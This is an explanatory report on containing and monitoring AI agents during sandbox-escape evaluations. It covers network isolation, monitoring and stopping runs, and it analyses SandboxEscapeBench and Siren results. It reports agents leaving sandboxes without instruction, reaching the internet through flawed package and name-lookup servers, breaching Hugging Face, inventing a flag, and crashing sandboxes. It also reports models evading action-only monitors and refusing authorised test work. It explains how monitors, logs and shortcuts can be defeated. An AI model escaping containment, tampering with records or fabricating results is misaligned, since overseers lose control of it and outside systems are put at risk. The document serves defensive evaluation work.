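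An agent can also download material from permitted hosts, so even a short list of hosts can give it a lot of help. A site that hosts code for millions of projects probably includes published exploits, and downloading an exploit shows a different skill from writing one.

The proxy or package server is also a target, because it accepts input from the agent and often has more network access. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that had taken over its VM from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent reached the internet through a flaw in the internal package server. OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access, except for a cached service for specific workflows. The evaluator has to check what each permitted service can reach and assume the agent can reach it too.

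Hawk's proxy is available on installations that run Nitro microVMs or gVisor, but an operator can turn it off, and sandboxes can then send any type of request to listed hosts. Most kinds of sandbox also run without the proxy and its request log when they are allowed to use the whole internet. All of an installation's sandboxes share one public address, so an outside organisation that complained about an attack could not tell the evaluator which run had caused it. With the proxy in place, the evaluator can look for the run in the log, although METR warns that the log can lose records.

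### A task that needs a package index

Suppose an agent has to compile a program during an escape test and needs Python packages. It would normally get them from PyPI, the public index of Python software. The evaluator could allow open internet access, allow access to PyPI through a proxy, or install the packages in the container image beforehand. The table assumes that the agent has escaped and controls the container host, and that the other paths out of the VM are closed.

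| Arrangement | What the escaped agent could reach | What it could send out |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Any public machine | Anything, including attacks and uploads |
| PyPI through Hawk's proxy | The index, its download server and the proxy itself | Data hidden in the addresses and headers of requests |
| Packages in the image | Nothing over the network | Nothing over the network |

Open internet access would let the agent install the few packages it needs, but would also let it attack unrelated companies or publish packages of its own.

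The proxy reduces this to two hosts, PyPI's index and the server that stores its files. Docker's documentation for its own sandboxes has a broader example policy, which refuses everything except package sources but counts all of GitHub and every subdomain of PyPI among them, including the one where package authors upload their work. Hawk lists exact hostnames, which would exclude the upload address, and its proxy would refuse the upload anyway. The agent could still install any package on PyPI, including ones useful for an attack.

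An organisation can also run its own copy of the index, called a mirror, so that sandboxes never contact the public one. OpenAI's package server was meant to work this way, to reduce direct external access and make installation more reliable. A mirror that fetches packages on request needs its own internet connection, which an agent can gain access to by exploiting a flaw in the mirror. A safer mirror would hold a fixed set of packages, have no route to the internet and accept no writes from the sandbox.

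Installing the packages beforehand is the best choice for most escape tests, because it leaves no service to attack. Inspect supports this with an option that uses only images already on the machine. AISI designed the option for computers that can't reach an image registry, and Inspect reports a missing image before any sample starts. Some of Inspect's own tools may also need to be downloaded in advance. Vercel describes a similar approach, where a sandbox starts with internet access, fetches what it needs, and loses access before untrusted code runs. In an escape test, the evaluator would have to remove access from outside the VM before the model's first command.

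With the network closed, someone has to predict which packages the agent will need, and the test may be less realistic. Leaving out something essential also creates a safety problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the intended one is impossible, and asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable. Running SandboxEscapeBench's solution scripts with the network closed would show whether any task depends on a download.

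### Testing every path from inside

Hawk does not yet test a sandbox's isolation automatically before a run, so researchers have to check the network rules themselves, and the rules are easy to misread. METR explains that when a sandbox uses Hawk's proxy, the sandbox's own list of permitted hosts is empty and the real list is in the proxy's rules. Someone who checked only the sandbox would wrongly conclude that it had no internet access.

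Telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access does not close the network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. OpenAI reported the same kind of error in tests by the same outside partner. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths among the checks that could have exposed the problem sooner, and it now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the sandbox. Inspect's harness makes that connection itself, so a VM used with Inspect does not need even that one.

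The most direct way to verify isolation is to start the same VM with the same network rules and try every network path out of it. The evaluator should run these checks as administrator on the container host, because that is where an escaped agent would be. Checks run inside the container might pass only because of restrictions that would no longer apply after an escape.

| Path | What to try | Result that passes |
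|---|---|---|
| Internet | Fetch a public page by name and by numeric address, then try other ports and protocols | No outside data arrives |
| Internal network | Contact an internal service that is known to be running | No connection |
| Metadata service | Request the machine's credentials | No credentials |
| Other runs | Start two samples and try to contact one from the other | No connection |
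| Management | Contact the harness, the hypervisor's control service and the cluster's control interface | No connection or login |
| Egress proxy | Request an unlisted host, attempt an upload, then repeat without the proxy settings | Every attempt fails |
| Provider-side tools | Send a model request with web search turned on | The provider or model proxy rejects it |

Provider-side tools never use the VM's network, so the check on them has to go through the harness. A name lookup can also leak data in the name itself if the server passes the lookup on to the internet. Vercel's most restrictive setting blocks lookups along with all other outgoing traffic.

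A failed connection is good evidence that a rule works only if the same attempt would have succeeded without the rule. The other machine might be switched off, or the test command might be wrong. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* rules this out by trying to copy the same GitHub repository in two sandboxes. The copy succeeds in the sandbox that has permission and fails in the other until a new rule permits it. An evaluator can do the same with a harmless test server, briefly opening the path to confirm that the check detects a working connection, then closing it and checking again.

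An apparent success can also mislead. In one Hawk arrangement, a microVM with no network card can reach the whole internet through a proxy. The proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so a scan would show every port as open. Name lookups also return a stand-in address whether or not the host exists. The check therefore has to exchange recognisable data with the other machine rather than rely on a connection opening.

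A fixed list of checks covers only the paths that someone thought of. Anthropic recommends that evaluators also have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by analysing the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape from it. It says this should happen under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and that the model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. In a nested escape test, the model would be trying to get past the outer VM and its network rules, so the second sandbox would have to enclose both. Anthropic advises testing at length because an evaluation may run hundreds or thousands of times, and over that many runs an agent could find even a path that it rarely discovers.

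## Watching and stopping a run from outside

Even a careful check before the run can miss an escape path, so someone also has to watch the run. Most security logging happens on the machine being monitored. A logging program gets data from the kernel about which programs have started and which files they have opened, then writes it to a disk that the same kernel controls. An agent that has taken over the kernel can delete those entries, feed the logging program false data or stop it. Records inside the tested container are even easier to tamper with, because in most of SandboxEscapeBench's tasks the agent is the administrator there from the start.

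Host-side monitoring puts the recorder outside an isolation boundary, so the agent would have to break that boundary before it could change a record. In a nested escape test, the recorder has to run outside the VM, on the physical host or another machine, because the agent's task is to escape the container and take over the container host inside the VM.

Records from inside the VM are still useful if they are copied out promptly, because entries copied before the agent took over the kernel remain good evidence. Later entries may be false. Marchand and colleagues assumed no monitoring, so anyone who runs their benchmark has to add it for the outer sandbox.

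### What each record shows

The harness keeps the fullest record, a transcript of every command the model sent, the output it received and any reasoning it wrote. An agent that has escaped only into the VM cannot edit this transcript. The reasoning can explain an unexpected escape route. In one shortcut that Marchand and colleagues found, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled a publicly known default key and where to download it. In another, the model identified the kernel version and chose a flaw the researchers had not planned for, even though it already had access to a compiled exploit for the planted flaw.

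The transcript covers only what passes through the harness. If the agent starts a program in the background, the transcript contains the command but nothing that the program does later. If the agent downloads a script and runs it, the script's contents may never appear. After an escape, the agent can also falsify the output.

Network and proxy logs record the traffic entering and leaving the VM, in detail that depends on the route. When Hawk gives a Nitro microVM full internet access through a proxy, METR specifies that the proxy logs each connection's host, port and number of bytes. Unlike Hawk's proxy for named hosts, it does not decrypt the traffic. On Kata's *open* network, the node running the VM logs each connection but blocks none.

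A log at the VM's edge doesn't record activity that stays inside the VM. For example, it would not have recorded either of the default logins in SandboxEscapeBench, though it could have recorded one agent downloading the key.

Hypervisor and physical-host logs record the VM as a single unit. They can show when it started, how much memory it used and whether it crashed, and an agent inside the VM cannot alter them. But they may show nothing when an agent escapes the container, because the agent is still inside the VM. An evaluator who rents the VM gets only the logs the cloud provider makes available.

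Process records from the guest (the system inside the VM) fill that gap. They can show a program starting outside the container or one program taking control of another, which is the most direct evidence of how an escape happened. However, these are the records the agent can alter once it controls the guest's kernel.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The guidance lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens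 through which an agent acts. This matters for an escape test on a rented VM because, if the agent obtained and used cloud credentials, the evidence would be in the cloud account's audit log. The agent could not change that log unless those credentials allowed it.

The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent gains access it should not have, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A decoy file on the container host would be little use in an escape test, because the agent is supposed to search that machine. A dummy server on a forbidden network would work better, as would a fake cloud credential that triggers an alarm when anyone tries to use it.

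### Recording in Hawk's Kata sandboxes

Hawk's Kata setup has one recorder inside the VM and one outside it. On the *lockdown* and *peer* networks, no program inside the VM can start until the recorder has logged the start, which slows some tasks. If ten seconds pass without a record, the program does not start, according to METR. Logging first matters because an ordinary log can lag behind events, so an exploit might take over the kernel before the log contained any entry about it.

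The VM halts if the recorder stops or if the VM loses the record of a program start, an attempt by one program to trace another, or a write to the directory through which Linux exposes running processes and kernel settings. METR ran 64 loops of program starts at once for 30 seconds without causing a refusal or a halt, so heavy legitimate work seems unlikely to stop a run. METR has never produced the halt in testing and does not know what it would look like in the node's logs, and no alarm covers it. The halt happens inside the VM, so an agent with full control of the VM's kernel might be able to prevent it.

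Outside the VM, the glovebox package records every byte that enters or leaves through the VM's network or its direct channel to the node. It terminates the VM when the recording passes about 8 GiB over the VM's life, or sooner on some nodes with more than four VMs, so an agent cannot use up the recording space and continue unrecorded. Command output and files that the harness copies in or out also count toward the limit, so METR advises putting large datasets in the image beforehand. An escape test that needs only shell commands and a short flag should rarely come near 8 GiB, and a run that did would be worth investigating.

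When a VM dies, the harness reports an error that names the pod and the node, but Kubernetes doesn't record why it died. The operator has to check the node's log, which contains one specific line if the VM ran out of memory and another if it used up its recording allowance. Hawk has an alarm for each. Running out of memory is the most common cause and is often benign, because the memory limit also has to cover the node's cache for the VM's disk. If the log is complete and contains neither line, METR tells operators to suspect the untested halt.

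Hawk sends the node's logs to Amazon's logging service, where they remain after the node is gone. They include the kernel log and the logs of the programs that start and manage the VM. These logs may be missing from the service if the node fails before its logging program starts, or if the operator has turned off log archiving. In either case, Amazon still keeps the kernel's messages for a while in the machine's console log.

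An evaluator who uses Vagrant or a rented VM would have to build something similar. The outside recorder and the copied logs are easy to reuse because they do not depend on what runs in the VM. The inside recorder is harder to reuse because glovebox supplies its own signed kernel, and some of SandboxEscapeBench's tasks need an old, flawed kernel.

### Telling an escape from a breach

Monitoring has to distinguish three events. In an intended escape, the agent gets into the container host through the planted weakness. In a shortcut, it gets the flag some other way. In outer-boundary contact, it tries to reach the hypervisor, the harness, another run or a forbidden network. Only outer-boundary contact should end the run at once.

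The US guidance makes a similar main distinction. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits on the task or human oversight. An escape into the container host is not an incident under this definition, because the evaluators asked for it. An unsuccessful attack on the outer boundary could be a "near-miss". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises this term as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

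That line is only as clear as the agent's instructions. SandboxEscapeBench names the VM as the agent's goal, but its prompt also says that the agent is "permitted to do anything necessary to complete the challenge". An agent that attacked the physical host to get the flag could be following those instructions. The prompt should say where the exercise ends, so that an agent that goes further is clearly acting without instruction. The prompt can't be the only safeguard, though. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, cautions against relying solely on prompts.

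The flag is the same string whether the agent escapes as intended or takes a shortcut, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish the two. This usually does not matter during the run, because a shortcut inside the VM threatens the result and not the evaluator's systems, and letting the agent finish gives the researchers a full record of its route. But a shortcut can also lead through the evaluator's own machines. Marchand and colleagues cite a hacking challenge in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker control service on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files. A stopping rule should therefore depend on what the agent accesses, regardless of its goal.

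Failed downloads are harder to classify. On a closed network, an agent may try to install a package from a public site, and stopping every run where this happens would ruin the measurement. The VM's operating system may also try to contact update or time servers. The evaluator can run the VM for a while without an agent to see how much traffic the operating system produces, then turn most of it off and treat the rest as background.

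| What the monitors show | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flag read through the planted weakness | Intended escape | Score the run and destroy the VM as usual |
| Flag read another way, all inside the VM | Shortcut | Let the run finish, then exclude the result and fix the VM |
| Blocked download from a public site | Probably an ordinary attempt to get a tool | Log it and review it later |
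| Attempt to reach the harness, hypervisor, metadata service or another run | Contact with the outer boundary | End the run at once |
| Data exchanged with a forbidden network | Failure of the outer sandbox | End the run and every other run with the same configuration |
| A recorder stops or loses records | Unknown | End the run at once |
| The VM crashes | A failed kernel exploit, or possibly an attack on the hypervisor | Check the physical host before starting another run |

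When a recorder fails, the evaluator can't tell an outage from tampering, which is a reason to end the run even though doing so will sometimes waste a good one. The Vanguard USA's account of the US guidance includes both monitor outages and tampering among the events that need a shutdown policy.

### Stopping the run

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Contact with the outer boundary calls for an automatic safeguard, because agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Participants in a NIST workshop warned of this, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

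In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a misconfigured name-lookup system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident involving Hugging Face, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents took more than 30 hours longer to breach Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. Either delay could be acceptable when an agent still has hours of work ahead of it, but would be too long if the agent had broken through the hypervisor onto a computer that also held the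 harness and its keys.

Live approval removes the delay by having a person review each tool call. METR recommends it for high-risk runs on Hawk, where the reviewer can end a run that goes beyond its scope. Live approval suits a short test better than one with a budget of 100 million tokens. The reviewer sees only what the agent asks the harness to do. A program the agent has already left running on the container host needs no further approval, so the automatic rules are still needed.

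Reviewer models can read far more than people can. OpenAI uses them to examine a model's reasoning and tool use, and it also uses probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity. An outside evaluator who can reach a model only through its provider's interface cannot install such probes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. A reviewer model should therefore also receive the agent's written reasoning where the provider makes it available.

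In an escape test, a reviewer model also needs precise instructions, because almost every command is part of an attack and a reviewer told only to flag hacking would raise alerts constantly. The reviewer also reads text that comes from the agent, which may try to manipulate it. Even a simple log collector can open a way through the sandbox boundary. Hawk does not let sandboxes set certain options for its log collector, because METR found that those options can make the collector read files outside the sandbox.

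The evaluator has to stop the VM from outside, so that any programs the agent left running end too. The safest order is to cut the VM's network, freeze it, copy what investigators will need and then destroy the VM. If there is any sign that the agent has reached the physical host, the evaluator has to disconnect the host from the network too, since software on it may no longer freeze the VM reliably.

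Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. The immediate command is better after contact with the outer boundary, but it also deletes the sandbox and its disk. Hawk rejects any task that would delay its sandbox's shutdown by more than 30 seconds, so a task cannot use a long clean-up period to keep running.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdown and to use short-lived, quickly revocable credentials. For a nested test, a rehearsal could start a VM without an agent, contact the dummy server from the container host, then time how long the VM keeps running. It would also test rules like Kata's halt, which nobody has yet seen work.

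After its Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. Real-time monitoring was one of three changes AISI required before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Keeping the evidence

The routine clean-up deletes evidence along with the VM. After contact with the outer boundary, the evaluator should save the VM's disk and memory before the clean-up starts. A copy of the disk alone would miss programs that existed only in memory. Saving a frozen copy is safer than using Inspect's option to skip the clean-up, which leaves the VM running. Anyone who later starts the saved copy should run it inside another VM, with no network access.

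Full copies of every VM would take a lot of storage, and most runs don't need them. Transcripts, network logs and configuration files are small enough to keep for every run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer which runs had used it. Anthropic could examine more than 141,000 past runs for contact with real systems because it still had records of them. For an escape test, the file for each run should at least list the VM image, the hypervisor version, the network rules and who approved them.

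Some events are found only in review after a run. Marchand and colleagues detect new shortcuts by checking the transcripts of successful escapes to see whether each agent used the planted weakness. To study behaviour more broadly, they searched all the transcripts automatically and had Claude Opus 4.6 read one for each combination of model and task. Each combination had five runs, so the model read about a fifth of the transcripts. That sample is reasonable for describing common behaviour, but it could easily miss a single attempt on the outer boundary.

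Comparing the transcripts with the outside logs would help find such an attempt. Each connection in the network log should match a command in the transcript or the background traffic measured beforehand. A connection that matches neither may come from a program that the agent left running, and the transcript would not reveal it.

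## Controlled escape tests run inside the nested setup

Once a container is inside a disposable VM, researchers can let agents attack it many times and count the escapes. The most complete published results come from SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI announced on 23 March 2026. Its developers soon added a second set of results because newer models did much better than those tested first.

### Eighteen tasks at five levels

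Marchand and colleagues based their tasks on a survey that divides container systems into five layers. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software (here Kubernetes) that manages containers across machines. Eight concern the runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. They left out application flaws, which depend on the program running in the container, and hardware attacks, which need special equipment and precise timing.

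Eight of the 18 tasks rely on a container with too much access rather than a software bug. The other ten use documented bugs with catalogue entries from 2016 to 2024. Every task has a reference solution script.

One security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, where 1 is an obvious misconfiguration and 5 requires deep knowledge of the system. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two of the three differed by more than two levels on any task. Their agreement was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

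The table shows the share of the five runs per task that succeeded, taken from the paper's full results. The first nine models had the 2.5-million-token budget, and the newer ones, including Claude Mythos Preview, had 100 million tokens.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
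| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 84% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the first two models: 50% overall for GPT-5, 49% for Opus 4.5, 40% for both at level 3, and no successes for either at levels 4 and 5. Errors cut some runs short, and excluding those runs would raise a percentage slightly. That would not explain the 14% for Opus 4.5 at level 5, which comes from two successful runs at one task.

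A later passage reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples, but this is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once. In the full results, Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%, and the later passage also reports that Mythos Preview had at least one success on 100%.

With only five runs per task, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The totals are more reliable than the result for any one task.

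### The first models

At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 28 of their 30 runs on the same three tasks and in none on the other four. Two of the three tasks give the container an excessive privilege, and the third has a flawed kernel. The 40% average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the models would do against any particular system, because their success depended heavily on the weakness.

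Smaller models did much worse overall but could still exploit the simplest mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18% but escaped every time in three of the six easiest tasks. Using a weak model therefore gives little protection to an operator who has made one of these mistakes. UK AISI observes that such mistakes arise easily in developer tools, improvised test harnesses and early agent prototypes.

Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of Opus 4.5's took over 100. In one run that Marchand and colleagues reproduce, Opus 4.5 made 47 tool calls. It tried and failed to open the VM's disk directly, then checked the container's privileges one by one and found an unusual one that allows broad file access. Its first program to exploit this privilege also failed, but it identified the error, corrected the program and read the flag.

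Other models gave up or went wrong on tasks that Opus 4.5 kept working on. On one runtime task, GPT-5.2 declared the escape impossible, DeepSeek-R1 invented a flag after 22 turns, and GPT-5-mini refused on policy grounds after about 30 turns. Even in runs they failed, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never stopped early.

This complicates the comparison between GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2, which scored only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also had high rates of refusal and early stopping, and in the appendix they attribute a large fraction of the affected GPT models' failures to refusals. In many of these refusals, the model asked for proof of authorisation before it would continue. A different prompt might have produced a higher score without any change in the model's ability.

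### More tokens, more attempts, and hints

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Many of the original runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

The trend averages over very different weaknesses, so a single task may not follow it. In the task that grants broad file access, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the task takes a minimum amount of work. In another, where the container can see the VM's running processes, successful runs varied widely in length. Marchand and colleagues conclude that longer runs help more with the first kind of task and additional runs help more with the second.

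Repeated runs quickly raise a model's chance of escaping at least once. If the model succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, that chance over *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Mythos Preview solved its hardest task in one run out of five. At that rate, it would have about an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten runs. Operators whose systems automatically restart failed agents give them these extra runs.

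The researchers also repeated the tests with hints for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Each hint named the type of weakness or the specific bug, so the agent only had to exploit it. On budgets below 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with hints, which suggests that finding the weakness is the main difficulty early in a run. On larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

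Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things about its surroundings while searching, and that a hint makes it stop searching too soon, but they did not test this explanation. The result suggests that keeping a sandbox's configuration secret would slow some agents without stopping them.

### Mythos Preview and the end of the public scale

Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In less than five months, the best result rose from 10 tasks solved at least once to all 18. Scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

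Some of that gain may come from the newer models' budget, which was 40 times larger. But Mythos Preview also did much better than other new models with the same budget. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in 68% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and GPT-5.5 in 64%.

The difficulty ratings fit these models less well than they fit the human experts. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed every level 4 run, but both succeeded in all five runs of one level 5 task. That task's shared folder contains a compiled exploit for the planted flaw, which probably makes the task easier than its rating suggests. The level 4 tasks require several steps in a Kubernetes cluster, and the agent can break the cluster along the way.

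Nobody appears to have published SandboxEscapeBench scores for later models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2. The public tasks would reveal little about a stronger model anyway, because Mythos Preview has already solved them all. AISI keeps a private test set for its own evaluations, partly to protect their integrity. A model may have read about public tasks during training, so a high score on them could partly reflect memory.

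The same concern applies to flags. One flag printed in the paper is a short English phrase, and if an evaluator reused it, a model that remembered it could submit it without escaping. AgentEscapeBench, another benchmark that runs escape tests inside disposable VMs, avoids this problem because its harness generates a new flag of 32 random characters for each sample, according to its *Proof Mechanics*.

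### Four shortcuts

The four shortcuts that agents found during development differ in what they mean for safety and for the scores.

| What the agent used | Did it defeat the container's isolation? | How the researchers responded |
|---|---|---|
| A default password for the VM | No | They disabled password logins |
| A publicly known login key for the VM | No | They let each VM replace the key when it starts |
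| An easier flaw in the 4.8.1 kernel | Yes, by an unintended route | They removed the affected kernel feature |
| An older flaw in the 4.4.1 kernel | Yes, by an unintended route | They removed a privilege from the container |

In the first case, the agent tried common usernames and passwords until one pair worked. In the second, Vagrant would normally have replaced its well-known key, but the researchers had mistakenly turned this off in their settings.

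Both login mistakes were in the outer sandbox, which is supposed to be the hardened part. A similar default login on the physical host could have let an agent escape the outer sandbox if the network allowed the connection.

The kernel shortcuts are less of a safety concern than the logins, because the outer sandbox has to contain an agent that controls the VM's kernel anyway. They also took real skill at escaping, which the logins did not. But both tasks are rated level 5, and both agents took an easier route than the rating describes, so counting these runs would have overstated the models' abilities.

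The response to the fourth shortcut may be incomplete. Marchand and colleagues removed a privilege but left the older flaw in the kernel, and the escape they outline does not appear to need that privilege. Opus 4.5 found this shortcut, and its two level 5 successes in the full results came on the same task. The main text reports no successes at level 5, possibly because it excluded those two runs as shortcuts, but the paper does not confirm this.

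It can be unclear what counts as a shortcut even when the setup has no mistakes. A reviewer model found that Claude models solved a few tasks by methods that differed from the reference solutions, and Marchand and colleagues treat this as evidence of capability. That is reasonable when judging whether a container can hold an agent, but such a run may have to be excluded when judging whether a model can exploit one particular flaw.

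The reviewer model also declined to classify some transcripts, especially from tasks whose exploits it considered harmful. Evaluators who use such a model to look for shortcuts need another way to review those transcripts.

AgentEscapeBench reduces the problem by separating the agent's workspace from the scored attempt. The agent works inside one VM and writes its exploit to a file. The harness then pauses that VM, starts a fresh one with the flag in it, and runs the exploit inside the sandbox under test. Changes the agent made to its workspace do not carry over. A default login in the VM image could still work, so the evaluator would have to check the image.

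The benchmark also has control tasks with no effective barrier. If a known solution fails on one of these, the harness is at fault. AgentEscapeBench's *Sandbox Families* pairs most of its sandboxes with such a control, for example a microVM with the flag on an attached disk.

### When the agent breaks its own sandbox

Marchand and colleagues counted how often agents crashed their sandbox in the 100-million-token runs. They searched the ends of failed runs for signs that the sandbox had stopped working, such as a long series of commands that all returned the same error. They flagged 75 runs. The whole VM stopped responding in 18, and only the container layer failed in the other 57. Those 57 included 15 in which the Kubernetes pod failed and 13, nearly all from GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the agent's shell no longer worked.

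The four models named in the results account for 68 of the 75. Marchand and colleagues also include a fifth, unnamed model in the count. They count crashes as failures in their published success rates. The last column below shows the rates recalculated from the published results without the crashed runs.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a crash | Success rate as published | Success rate without crashed runs |
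|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 68% | About 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% | 77% |

Both columns are imperfect measures of ability. The published rate gives the same score to an agent that was close to escaping when the VM crashed and one that had no idea what to do. Leaving out the crashed runs overstates ability, because crashes mostly happen on harder tasks and the remaining runs are easier on average. It also favors models that use reckless exploits, because the crashes they cause don't count.

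The effect is largest at level 4. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten runs there, and all seven involved a crash. Its 30% success rate could mean that the tasks are hard or that their Kubernetes clusters break easily. Crashes also make it difficult to tell whether more tokens would help. On the harder tasks, the success rate stopped rising as the token budget grew, but an agent cannot use the rest of its budget once its sandbox breaks. In half of the crashed runs, the sandbox broke within the first 11% of the transcript.

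Marchand and colleagues defend their scoring by arguing that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is plausible for a closely watched system, but in their threat model nobody is monitoring and the agent has no need for stealth. Some real systems also restart a crashed container automatically, so the agent might lose only one attempt.

Crashes also affected the record of the models' behaviour. GPT-5.5 used language resembling a refusal in 35.6% of its runs, mostly after the sandbox had broken. When they could not continue, several of the newer models used the flag submission tool to try to report the problem to the evaluators. A simple count of refusals or wrong flags would make these models look less cooperative or less honest than they were.

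A better scoring method would report crashes separately and give the agent a new VM after each one. AgentEscapeBench partly does this. Its harness discards the scoring VM after every attempt, so an exploit that crashes the VM does not end the run. It also records crashes as a separate, low-severity result, although no task currently counts a crash as a success.

### Escaping without instructions

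Every agent in SandboxEscapeBench is told to escape, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would try on its own. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) studied this at Anthropic by giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placing something useful for the task outside. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a second barrier contains the agent. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), an agent that escapes lands in another sandbox with no connection to the real world.

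Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 simulated environments. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases. This figure includes looking outside and failed attempts to get something there, so it is not an escape rate. The scenarios are also more tempting than ordinary work. The models rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate of reaching outside fell to about 2% or less.

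Siren therefore measures whether agents are willing to cross a boundary, while SandboxEscapeBench mostly measures whether they are able to. An agent that gets through a barrier only when told to is a smaller risk in ordinary use, but it would still be dangerous if an attacker could give it instructions. The large effect of a clear prompt also suggests that some models in Siren did not understand where the boundary was. An agent in an escape test has been told to cross the boundary, so describing the inner sandbox's rules would not restrain it.

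### Whether to publish the tasks

Publishing an escape benchmark could help attackers. Anyone can download the 18 tasks and try to improve an agent on them, and the paper includes parts of some exploits.

Marchand and colleagues reply that the models exploited only well-known misconfigurations and flaws that the researchers had added on purpose, so the work gives attackers no new capability. They also say the nested design is safer than the unprotected tests people could already run. AISI limited the public release to known types of vulnerability.

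The reply is convincing about individual exploits, because the paper cites a public source for every task. It is less convincing about the benchmark as a whole, because it doesn't address the possibility that someone could use a set of working environments with automatic scoring to train a model to escape. Still, a capable attacker could build a similar set from the same public sources, so the release mainly saves time.

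Escape tests would be publicly available even if SandboxEscapeBench had been withheld. Inspect Evals' SandboxBench includes eight challenges that involve breaking out of Docker containers, three on sending data past network filters, and four on finding planted credentials.

Defenders can use the tasks too. The security company Edera ran all of them against its own isolation product, and its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports no escapes from a properly configured deployment. Edera has a commercial interest in this result, which also excludes badly configured deployments, even though models exploit configuration mistakes most reliably. The tasks are public, so a customer or competitor can repeat the test.

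The arguments for publishing tasks built on known flaws outweigh those against. They would not justify releasing tasks built on zero-days, because attackers could exploit those flaws before defenders had a chance to fix them. But outsiders cannot check AISI's results on tasks that are kept private.

### The barrier outside the test

SandboxEscapeBench cannot show whether the outer VM would contain an agent that tried to break out of it, because hypervisor escapes were out of scope. The researchers reported no escape to the physical host in the 1,253 completed runs, but an agent that had read the flag had no reason to go further. The 18 VM crashes also provide little evidence, since a failed attack on the VM's own kernel is enough to explain a crash and the researchers reported no attempts on the hypervisor.

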